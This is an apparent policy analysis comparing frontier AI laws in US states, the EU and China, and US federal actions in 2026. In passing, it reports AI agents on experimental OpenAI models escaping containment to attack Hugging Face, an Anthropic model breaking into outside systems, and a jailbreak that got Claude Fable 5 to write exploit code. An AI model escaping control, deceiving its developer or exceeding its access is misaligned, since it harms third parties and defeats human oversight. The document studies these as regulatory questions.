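State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was close to SB 1047. It would have required large developers to write a safety protocol, hire an independent auditor every year and put appropriate safeguards in place. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation.

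The legislature removed the audit and the employee protections before passing the bill in June, but the New York State Senate's final text kept the ban and the court orders. On the day of the Senate vote, Gounardes (2025) compared the bill's safeguards to seatbelts and airbags. The comparison suited the June text, which set a standard for the product itself, but it suits the present law less well because developers now choose their own safeguards.

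Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. She wrote in her approval memorandum, excerpted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement". Lawmakers introduced the promised amendment on January 6, 2026, and she signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the core of the act with text that mostly follows SB 53.

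| | March 2025, as introduced | June 2025, as passed | March 2026, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audit | Required | None | None |
| Release that creates an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Court order to stop a violation | Available to the attorney general | Available to the attorney general | Not provided |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | None | None |
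| Registration | None | None | Required |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 5% of the computing cost of training the developer's frontier models | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 15% of that cost | $30 million | $3 million |

For a company that had spent $1 billion on computing to train its frontier models, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million and then to $1 million.

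The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still stricter than California's law in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can consider requiring developers to report or publish more.

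The largest addition is registration. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the office's costs. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) also describes the amendment as adding registration requirements. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three people officials can contact. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the information in the statement changes.

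This requirement has one of the three features of a license, because operating without a current statement is unlawful. It lacks the other two, because the law gives the office no power to reject a complete statement over the company's safety practices and no procedure for withdrawing a registration. The statement also doesn't describe the developer's models. A company that fails to file faces a penalty, after a hearing, of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year. That is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for the smallest company the rule covers.

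To turn registration into approval, the legislature would have to give the office a safety standard to apply and a power to refuse. A critic could object that the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could demand test results and treat disappointing ones as an incomplete filing. That would be the kind of registration that Guha and colleagues warned is really a license. But the act gives the office little help with such a plan, since the listed sanctions are fines and unpaid fees, and the extra requirements it may consider concern reporting and publication.

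### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on "the same core regulatory template". The law uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's law and the same fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its registration duty is also almost identical to New York's, except that Illinois requires developers to renew their statements every year.

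Illinois adds an outside audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from transparency to verification. California's working group had also wanted outside checks, so the Illinois law comes closer to "trust but verify" than California's does.

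Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result.

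The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on frameworks and publication. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor must examine what the developer did as well as what it published. The auditor must then report whether the developer substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority.

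The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is any good. If a company's policy allowed it to release a model with serious biological risks and few safeguards, and the company followed that policy, the auditor could report no violations. An auditor who found a violation would recommend better ways to comply with the policy, not a safer policy.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Under the act, officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a version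 with permitted redactions, which can cover trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

The act does not let the auditor or the state use the audit to delay a model's release, whereas the June 2024 draft of SB 1047 gave auditors a veto. The audit happens once a year, and a developer can release models before, during and after it. A bad or missing report gives the attorney general evidence for a fine. A shortage of qualified auditors could therefore cost a developer money, but it would not keep a model off the market.

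The table compares the three laws with the eight steps from a voluntary promise to a license.

| Step | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary promise | Large developers must now have a framework | Same, from 2027 | Same, from 2028 |
| 2. Transparency duty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Incident reporting | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
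| 4. Registration | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| 5. Independent audit | No | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
| 6. Conduct duty with penalties | In part: developers must follow their own frameworks | In part, same rule | In part, same rule |
| 7. Power to block a particular model | No | No | No |
| 8. License for every covered model | No | No | No |

### When a model crosses its developer's own threshold

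A hypothetical company has $2 billion in revenue in March 2028, when all three laws are fully in force. One rule in its framework bars it from selling a model that can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon, unless safeguards block that help. Tests show that its new model can give such help. The company operates in all three states and has already registered in New York and Illinois.

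The company does not have to tell any state right away, because a dangerous ability that shows up in a test is not in itself a critical safety incident. If the company assesses the catastrophic risk of using the model internally, it will have to send each state a summary, usually within three months. It does not need to register again, because its disclosure statements cover the company and its contacts, which have not changed.

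The company might add the safeguards, check that they work and release the model with a report on the tests and the steps it took. That would satisfy all three laws, and the company wouldn't need anyone's permission to release the model. The auditor under Illinois's law would later check that the company had followed its procedures.

If the company instead released the model without the safeguards, it would break the law in all three states. The maximum fines for a first violation would total $3 million, or 0.15% of the company's revenue. Safety staff in California and Illinois could report the violation to the attorney general and be legally protected from retaliation, but New York's act doesn't provide this protection. The auditor in Illinois would have to describe the breach in its report, but if it delivered the report in December, the public might not see the report until January 2029,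 ten months after the release.

The company might also rewrite the rule first. None of the laws sets a minimum level of safety for a framework, so the company could decide that weaker safeguards were enough. It would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, and it could not mislead the public about the risk. This freedom to rewrite the rules is the main limit on the duty to follow a framework, because the duty does much less about a company that openly abandons its rules than about one that quietly ignores them.

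None of the three acts lets an official stop a model's release. The June 2025 version of New York's bill would have let the attorney general ask a judge to block a release as unreasonably dangerous, even if the company's framework permitted it. But all three acts leave other laws in place, and California has already turned to those laws.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The first known accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project filed a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune described the complaint as a possible precedent. The dispute was over ambiguous wording in the company's own framework, and such disputes are likely to be common when companies draft the rules they must follow.

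California acted more forcefully after an incident in July. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents that OpenAI was supposed to keep inside its research environment. The state alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were escaping. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

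Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August. In late September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, and his office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

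The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, both decades older than SB 53. The unfair competition law covers business practices that violate other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could support part of such a case. The state is also asking for an injunction, which SB 53 does not offer against a developer that breaks its framework. If the state wins, a judge could restrict how OpenAI develops and tests its models, which no official can do under SB 53.

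SB 53 also covers this kind of incident poorly. It treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. A cyberattack that injures nobody seems to qualify only if the damage reaches catastrophic levels, or if the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore fall outside the 15-day reporting rule, although the legislature presumably wanted to hear about such events.

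The lawsuit shows that a company's voluntary statements can create legal risk even without an AI statute such as SB 53. Part of the state's case is that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. A company that publishes a safety commitment and doesn't keep it may face a deception claim.

### A climb or a retreat?

Each enacted law went further than the last. California required frameworks and incident reports in September 2025, New York added registration in March 2026, and Illinois added audits that July. Newsom's signing statement had described California's law, SB 53, as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois used it as one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's amendment as bringing the state closer to California's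 law.

The bills mostly became weaker over time. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act both required audits, banned unreasonably dangerous releases, and let courts enforce the ban. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul negotiated the ban out of the RAISE Act. Illinois now has the strictest law, but it is weaker than SB 1047 as California's legislature passed it in August 2024. The laws seem to escalate when the comparison starts with SB 53, partly because lawmakers had already tried and failed to enact stricter rules.

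The audit requirement complicates this account because it reappeared in Illinois, in a clause that closely follows the one New York deleted in 2025. Both would make a large developer "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", with the same 90-day grace period and similar report contents. So legislators in one state can reuse a duty that another state rejected. Critics could reasonably expect the same of New York's dropped ban on dangerous releases, which is a single sentence that any legislator can copy. If it returned, it would again let a judge stop a model, without requiring other developers to seek approval.

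This copying between states means that one law makes the next more likely. Voluntary frameworks came first and supplied the duty that all three laws share. They don't explain the registration clause, which New York added during negotiations, and the immediate model for Illinois's audit was an earlier bill. Company policies had also encouraged outside checks, but Illinois chose to make them compulsory even though those policies were already public and California had not required such checks.

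The three laws also require yearly recommendations on revising them. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of who is covered. According to that law's findings, smaller developers may one day need regulating too. New York's office must suggest changes to its act each year from 2028, and Illinois's agency must do the same from 2029. These reports could lead to stricter or looser rules, but they go to legislators, who would still have to vote for any power to approve models.

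So far, lawmakers have accepted rules that require developers to disclose information, register, and undergo checks on whether they kept their commitments. Governors have twice had to decide on a rule that let someone other than the developer judge whether a model was safe enough to release, and the rule failed both times. Two cases are limited evidence, and all three legislatures voted before the attack on Hugging Face. The next bill with such a rule will be a better test, because legislators will be voting after an AI developer lost control of its own models.

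## Do the European Union and China require permission to release a model?

The European Union does not require permission to release a model, although its officials can take one off the market. China in practice requires permission for chatbots and other generative AI services that a company offers to the public. European regulators borrowed heavily from companies' safety frameworks but did not require a license, whereas Chinese regulators wrote their rules before any company had published a scaling policy.

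### What developers owe under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced abilities could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. It sets no minimum revenue for developers.

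*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter rules apply, but the developer can still train and sell the model. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, and the developer must then wait six months before asking it to reconsider.

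*Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists the main duties. A developer must test its model, and this must include attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

EU law requires developers to reduce risks, so the European Commission can judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Officials in California, New York and Illinois can't do this under their new AI laws.

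### Where company frameworks come in

Safety frameworks appear in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Article 55 itself doesn't mention them. The first commitment in the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is to adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", according to the Future of Life Institute.

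The chapter is built around the if-then structure of the company policies. A signatory defines tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and plans safeguards for each tier. It goes ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It also writes a report on each model, much like the system cards that developers already published. Three of the four dangers it must examine also appear in company frameworks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The fourth is harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list earlier in 2025.

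The chapter also includes duties to the state that a company's own policy would not normally contain. Signatories give their framework and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They normally deliver a model report by the time of release, but don't have to wait for a reply. They have two to 15 days to make a first report on a serious incident, depending on the harm.

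There is good evidence that the companies' work influenced the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Code's drafters took feedback from developers. One vice-chair was Markus Anderljung, who led the writing of the 2023 white paper in which voluntary practices were expected to become a basis for regulation. In May 2024, between the first scaling policies and the Code, leading AI companies also promised governments at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

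*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the Code with the Seoul promises, six American state bills and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for a safety framework, published in some form, and for risk assessment and mitigation. CSIS attributes this to "a complex coevolution between governments and companies", and influence has gone both ways. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on existing company policies.

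The frameworks probably had much less influence on the Act itself. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023, less than three months after Anthropic published the first scaling policy. Legislators had already decided to make developers assess and reduce serious risks, and the frameworks later gave regulators a practical way to describe how. Without the frameworks, the duty would still exist, but the Commission would have needed another way to apply it.

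Companies can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told others to expect more requests for information. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Article 55 doesn't require the developer to wait for the Commission's assessment before release. If it did, this requirement could become a form of approval.

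### The power to block since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It intends to begin with technical discussions, which it calls "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If those discussions fail, it can demand documents and then test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

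*Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, allows these evaluations when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when officials want to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), its source code and the computers that run it. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

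*Article 93* in the European Commission's text lets officials who find a problem request safeguards or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can back these requests with a fine under *Article 101* of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, including those with no revenue. A company with $2 billion in revenue could be fined up to $60 million, compared with a combined maximum of $3 million for first violations of the three American state laws.

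Article 93 also lets the Commission turn a voluntary promise into a binding one. If a developer under scrutiny offers safeguards during talks, the Commission can make them compulsory and close the matter. This codifies the promise for that company, but does not oblige its rivals to do the same or require anyone to seek permission for the next model.

Emergency orders are the closest the EU comes to licensing. The implementing regulation, in force since August 10 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage, and the Commission must have preliminary grounds to think that the developer broke the AI Act.

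The regulation mainly lets the Commission move sooner, since the Act had already given it the power to request a model's withdrawal. Critics of licensing could still reasonably call this escalation by an agency, because the Commission adopted the regulation without a new vote in the European Parliament. A developer might challenge an emergency order in court, since the regulation is based on provisions about how the Commission evaluates models and imposes fines, and Article 93 does not mention emergency orders.

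European officials therefore have a power to block. They can judge whether a model is safe enough and remove it if it is not, which are two of the three features of a license. The European rules lack the third, a ban on releasing a model without permission. A developer that has notified the Commission, tested its model, added safeguards and delivered its report can release the model that day, even if nobody at the AI Office has read the report.

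A staff shortage would therefore result in some models being released unexamined rather than delayed. Christoph describes the unit supervising the most advanced models as small and cites a recommendation that the Commission expand its supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030.

The arrangement could still become de facto licensing if developers held back models until the AI Office was satisfied. Regular private talks make this easier, because a company may prefer a short delay to a later recall. The Commission describes the talks as a way to check compliance and support developers, not as clearance for release.

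### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers concerns accidents during model testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet and broke into the systems of three outside organizations. The Commission's power to fine developers took effect days after the Hugging Face attack became public. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

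The European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on October 9 to discuss models that escape control. On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

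The next step would be formal proceedings, which could end in fines. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open proceedings in December or wait until January. As of December 6, the Commission had not announced any. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

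The Commission may not have the authority to punish the companies for these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the tests. But Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment. Article 55 partly supports that view, because it covers risks from a model's development. The lawyers' argument is stronger for a model that the company had never released than for one already on sale.

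A license to release models would not have prevented these incidents either, because they happened in testing. Licensing could have prevented them only if a government had required permission to develop models, which few current proposals would do.

### China's filing system

China's main rule is Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures with six other agencies in July 2023. Article 17 requires a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers nearly any public chatbot. A company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China is exempt.

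On paper, the filing looks like registration. The procedure comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which require companies to file within ten working days of starting a service. If the documents are complete, the regulator must record the filing and issue a number within 30 working days. The Measures cover administrative licenses separately, and a provider needs one only if another law requires it. An April 2023 draft had required companies to submit a security assessment before offering a service to the public, but the final Article 17 omits the word "before".

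The security assessment makes China's system stricter than that. Rules from 2018 required companies to submit an assessment report before launching a new online service that could influence public opinion. For generative AI, the regulator created a separate filing process in which officials examine the service before its public launch. Baidu, for example, tested its chatbot Ernie Bot with limited groups of users from March 2023 and opened it to everyone on August 31, after the regulator cleared it.

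A technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, shows what an applicant has to prove. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. In one test, at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 or more questions must be acceptable. In another, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions the company has marked as off limits. It must also answer most harmless questions, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

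The regulator announced that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024. It did not say how many had failed or given up, so the figure doesn't show how hard approval is to get. Officials can also order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. The Chinese system therefore has all three features of a license in practice for public services, even though the 2023 Measures call the procedure a filing. It controls access to the public rather than the training of models. Its tests mostly cover what a chatbot says, whereas company frameworks mostly cover what a model could help someone do.

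### What the Chinese case can prove

The Measures came out two months before Anthropic's first scaling policy and grew out of even older rules for controlling online content. A government can therefore require prior approval without voluntary safety frameworks, though one example can't rule out that frameworks sometimes make approval more likely. China's government already had a powerful internet regulator and broad control over published speech, so it had little need for companies' tests and promises. These might make more of a difference in a country where officials have less power.

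China's experience is more useful as a warning that registration can become approval. Its officials turned a filing into an approval through administrative practice, without a statute that called it a license. They could do this because they had a standard for judging the service and the power to block its public release. The offices that will register developers in New York and Illinois have no such standard or power.

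## Did the US government license AI models in 2026?

From June 12 to June 30, 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get an export license before letting foreign nationals use two of its models. No American statute requires approval for new AI models in general, and the White House denies granting any such approval. But in June OpenAI also held back its next model at officials' request, and opened it to the public only after getting what the company called a green light. Whether this counts as licensing depends largely on how free OpenAI was to refuse.

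### From an "FDA for AI" to a voluntary review

The Trump administration took office opposed to AI regulation. It began to reconsider in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find software flaws. Taken literally, a May 6 statement by Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, was a proposal for licensing. He said the White House might create a process for releasing risky new models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

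Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and David Sacks, by then the former AI czar, quickly played it down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Hassett himself then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

The White House settled on a voluntary review and invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch President Trump sign the order on May 21. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on their way. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had phoned the president that morning. He reportedly told Trump that people in the industry worried a voluntary review could become de facto licensing. The draft disclaimed mandatory licensing, but according to Tech Policy Press, Sacks feared that the reviews might become mandatory one day.

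This is a stepping-stone argument from one of the best-known critics of AI regulation, but he feared a voluntary government program rather than company safety frameworks. Trump also faced pressure from the other side. Days before the canceled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's political movement had urged him to make testing mandatory.

Trump signed a revised order on June 2. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), it was nearly identical to the May draft but gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90.

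### What the order allowed

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing those models.

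A participating developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early. The 30 days came before the release to these partners, so the public could wait longer. The order set no test for biological weapons or loss of control, though company frameworks usually cover both.

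Section 3(c) provides that "nothing in this section" authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore can't cite the voluntary review as their authority to license models. The clause leaves their existing powers intact, and section 5 expressly preserves the authority that other laws give them. This is narrower than the explicit ban on an FDA for AI that Lennett describes.

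Reactions to the order split much as they had over earlier proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer acknowledged that it stopped short of formal licensing but called its voluntary nature a fiction. He warned that such open-ended orders give officials more ways to control AI, including the content of model outputs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the opposite problem, that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

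### The order against Anthropic

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic did not need government approval to launch.

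Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Sacks and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sacks said that it made a cyber weapon usable, and that the administration resorted to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws that were already known.

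Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could produce the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its older and smaller models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many security experts also said the jailbreak unlocked nothing that other models didn't already offer. If they were right, the order did little to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, who could have used another model.

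The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license for any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, to access either model, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. The R Street Institute reports that both were off by midnight.

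### How an "is informed" letter works

The legal power came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The bureau usually imposes a license requirement by adding a product to a public list, often after inviting comments. It can instead send one company a private "is informed" letter, which requires a license for a certain kind of transaction and takes effect at once.

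The bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because it covered foreigners everywhere instead of a few named buyers. Rozenshtein writes that with this letter the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model for the first time.

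The letter fit its legal basis poorly. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter also covered people outside that group, such as a Canadian accountant, and it did not explain how either model could be used for military intelligence. The department also cited a provision allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

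The letter was private and quick partly because fewer people had to agree to it. In July, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes a license requirement. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

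### Is using a model online an export?

A company exports something by sending it abroad. It can also make a "deemed export" by releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Typing a question into Fable and getting an answer probably fits neither description.

Fable's weights are the best candidate for an export, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But users never receive the weights, which stay on the servers that run the model. A control on the weights alone would therefore have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but not ordinary customers.

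Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That might justify blocking those answers, but it is a weak basis for also stopping a user in France from getting help with a spreadsheet, unless Anthropic's filters were so poor that only a complete ban would work. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters were that poor.

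The department could also argue that access to the model is itself a release of technology, because a rival could ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues against this. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. Distillation is also laborious, so it would be odd to treat it more strictly.

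Members of Congress also seem to have doubted that export law already covered foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to them.

Anthropic complied with the directive within hours, before a company called Legion Legaltech sued over it on June 23. A government can get what it wants with a weak legal theory if the company complies before a court tests it, and a company that sells to governments and large businesses has strong reasons to comply.

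### How Anthropic got its models back

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations or to its own foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place. He reserved the right to change the license requirements, and to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable stayed in force until June 30, when the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day.

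The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, to tell them about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for government testing. To get the requirement lifted, it also trained a new automated filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

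For those 18 days, the rules had all three features of a license. Anthropic could not lawfully give foreigners access without permission, Lutnick judged whether its safeguards were good enough, and he could revoke permission. But the department was using a license requirement to recall two models already on sale. It did not tell other developers to apply before releasing their models, or tell Anthropic to apply for its next one. On the eight-step scale, this was a power to block particular models.

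### OpenAI waits for a green light

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a better test of de facto licensing, because officials stepped in before its release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, made the request. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman. A person familiar with the matter said Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

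OpenAI had been planning an open launch. Instead, on June 26, it began a preview for about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. The public accounts don't settle whether the government approved each customer or just received a list, which would have given it less control.

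OpenAI's safety framework did not call for this delay. The company had tested the most powerful version, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found it did not reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The model could find bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

The public launch came on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the green light after further testing by the Commerce Department's CAISI and meetings with the company. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about release "rest entirely with the companies". But *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI had said it received a green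 light. Altman said the company made many changes during the talks but did not say what they were.

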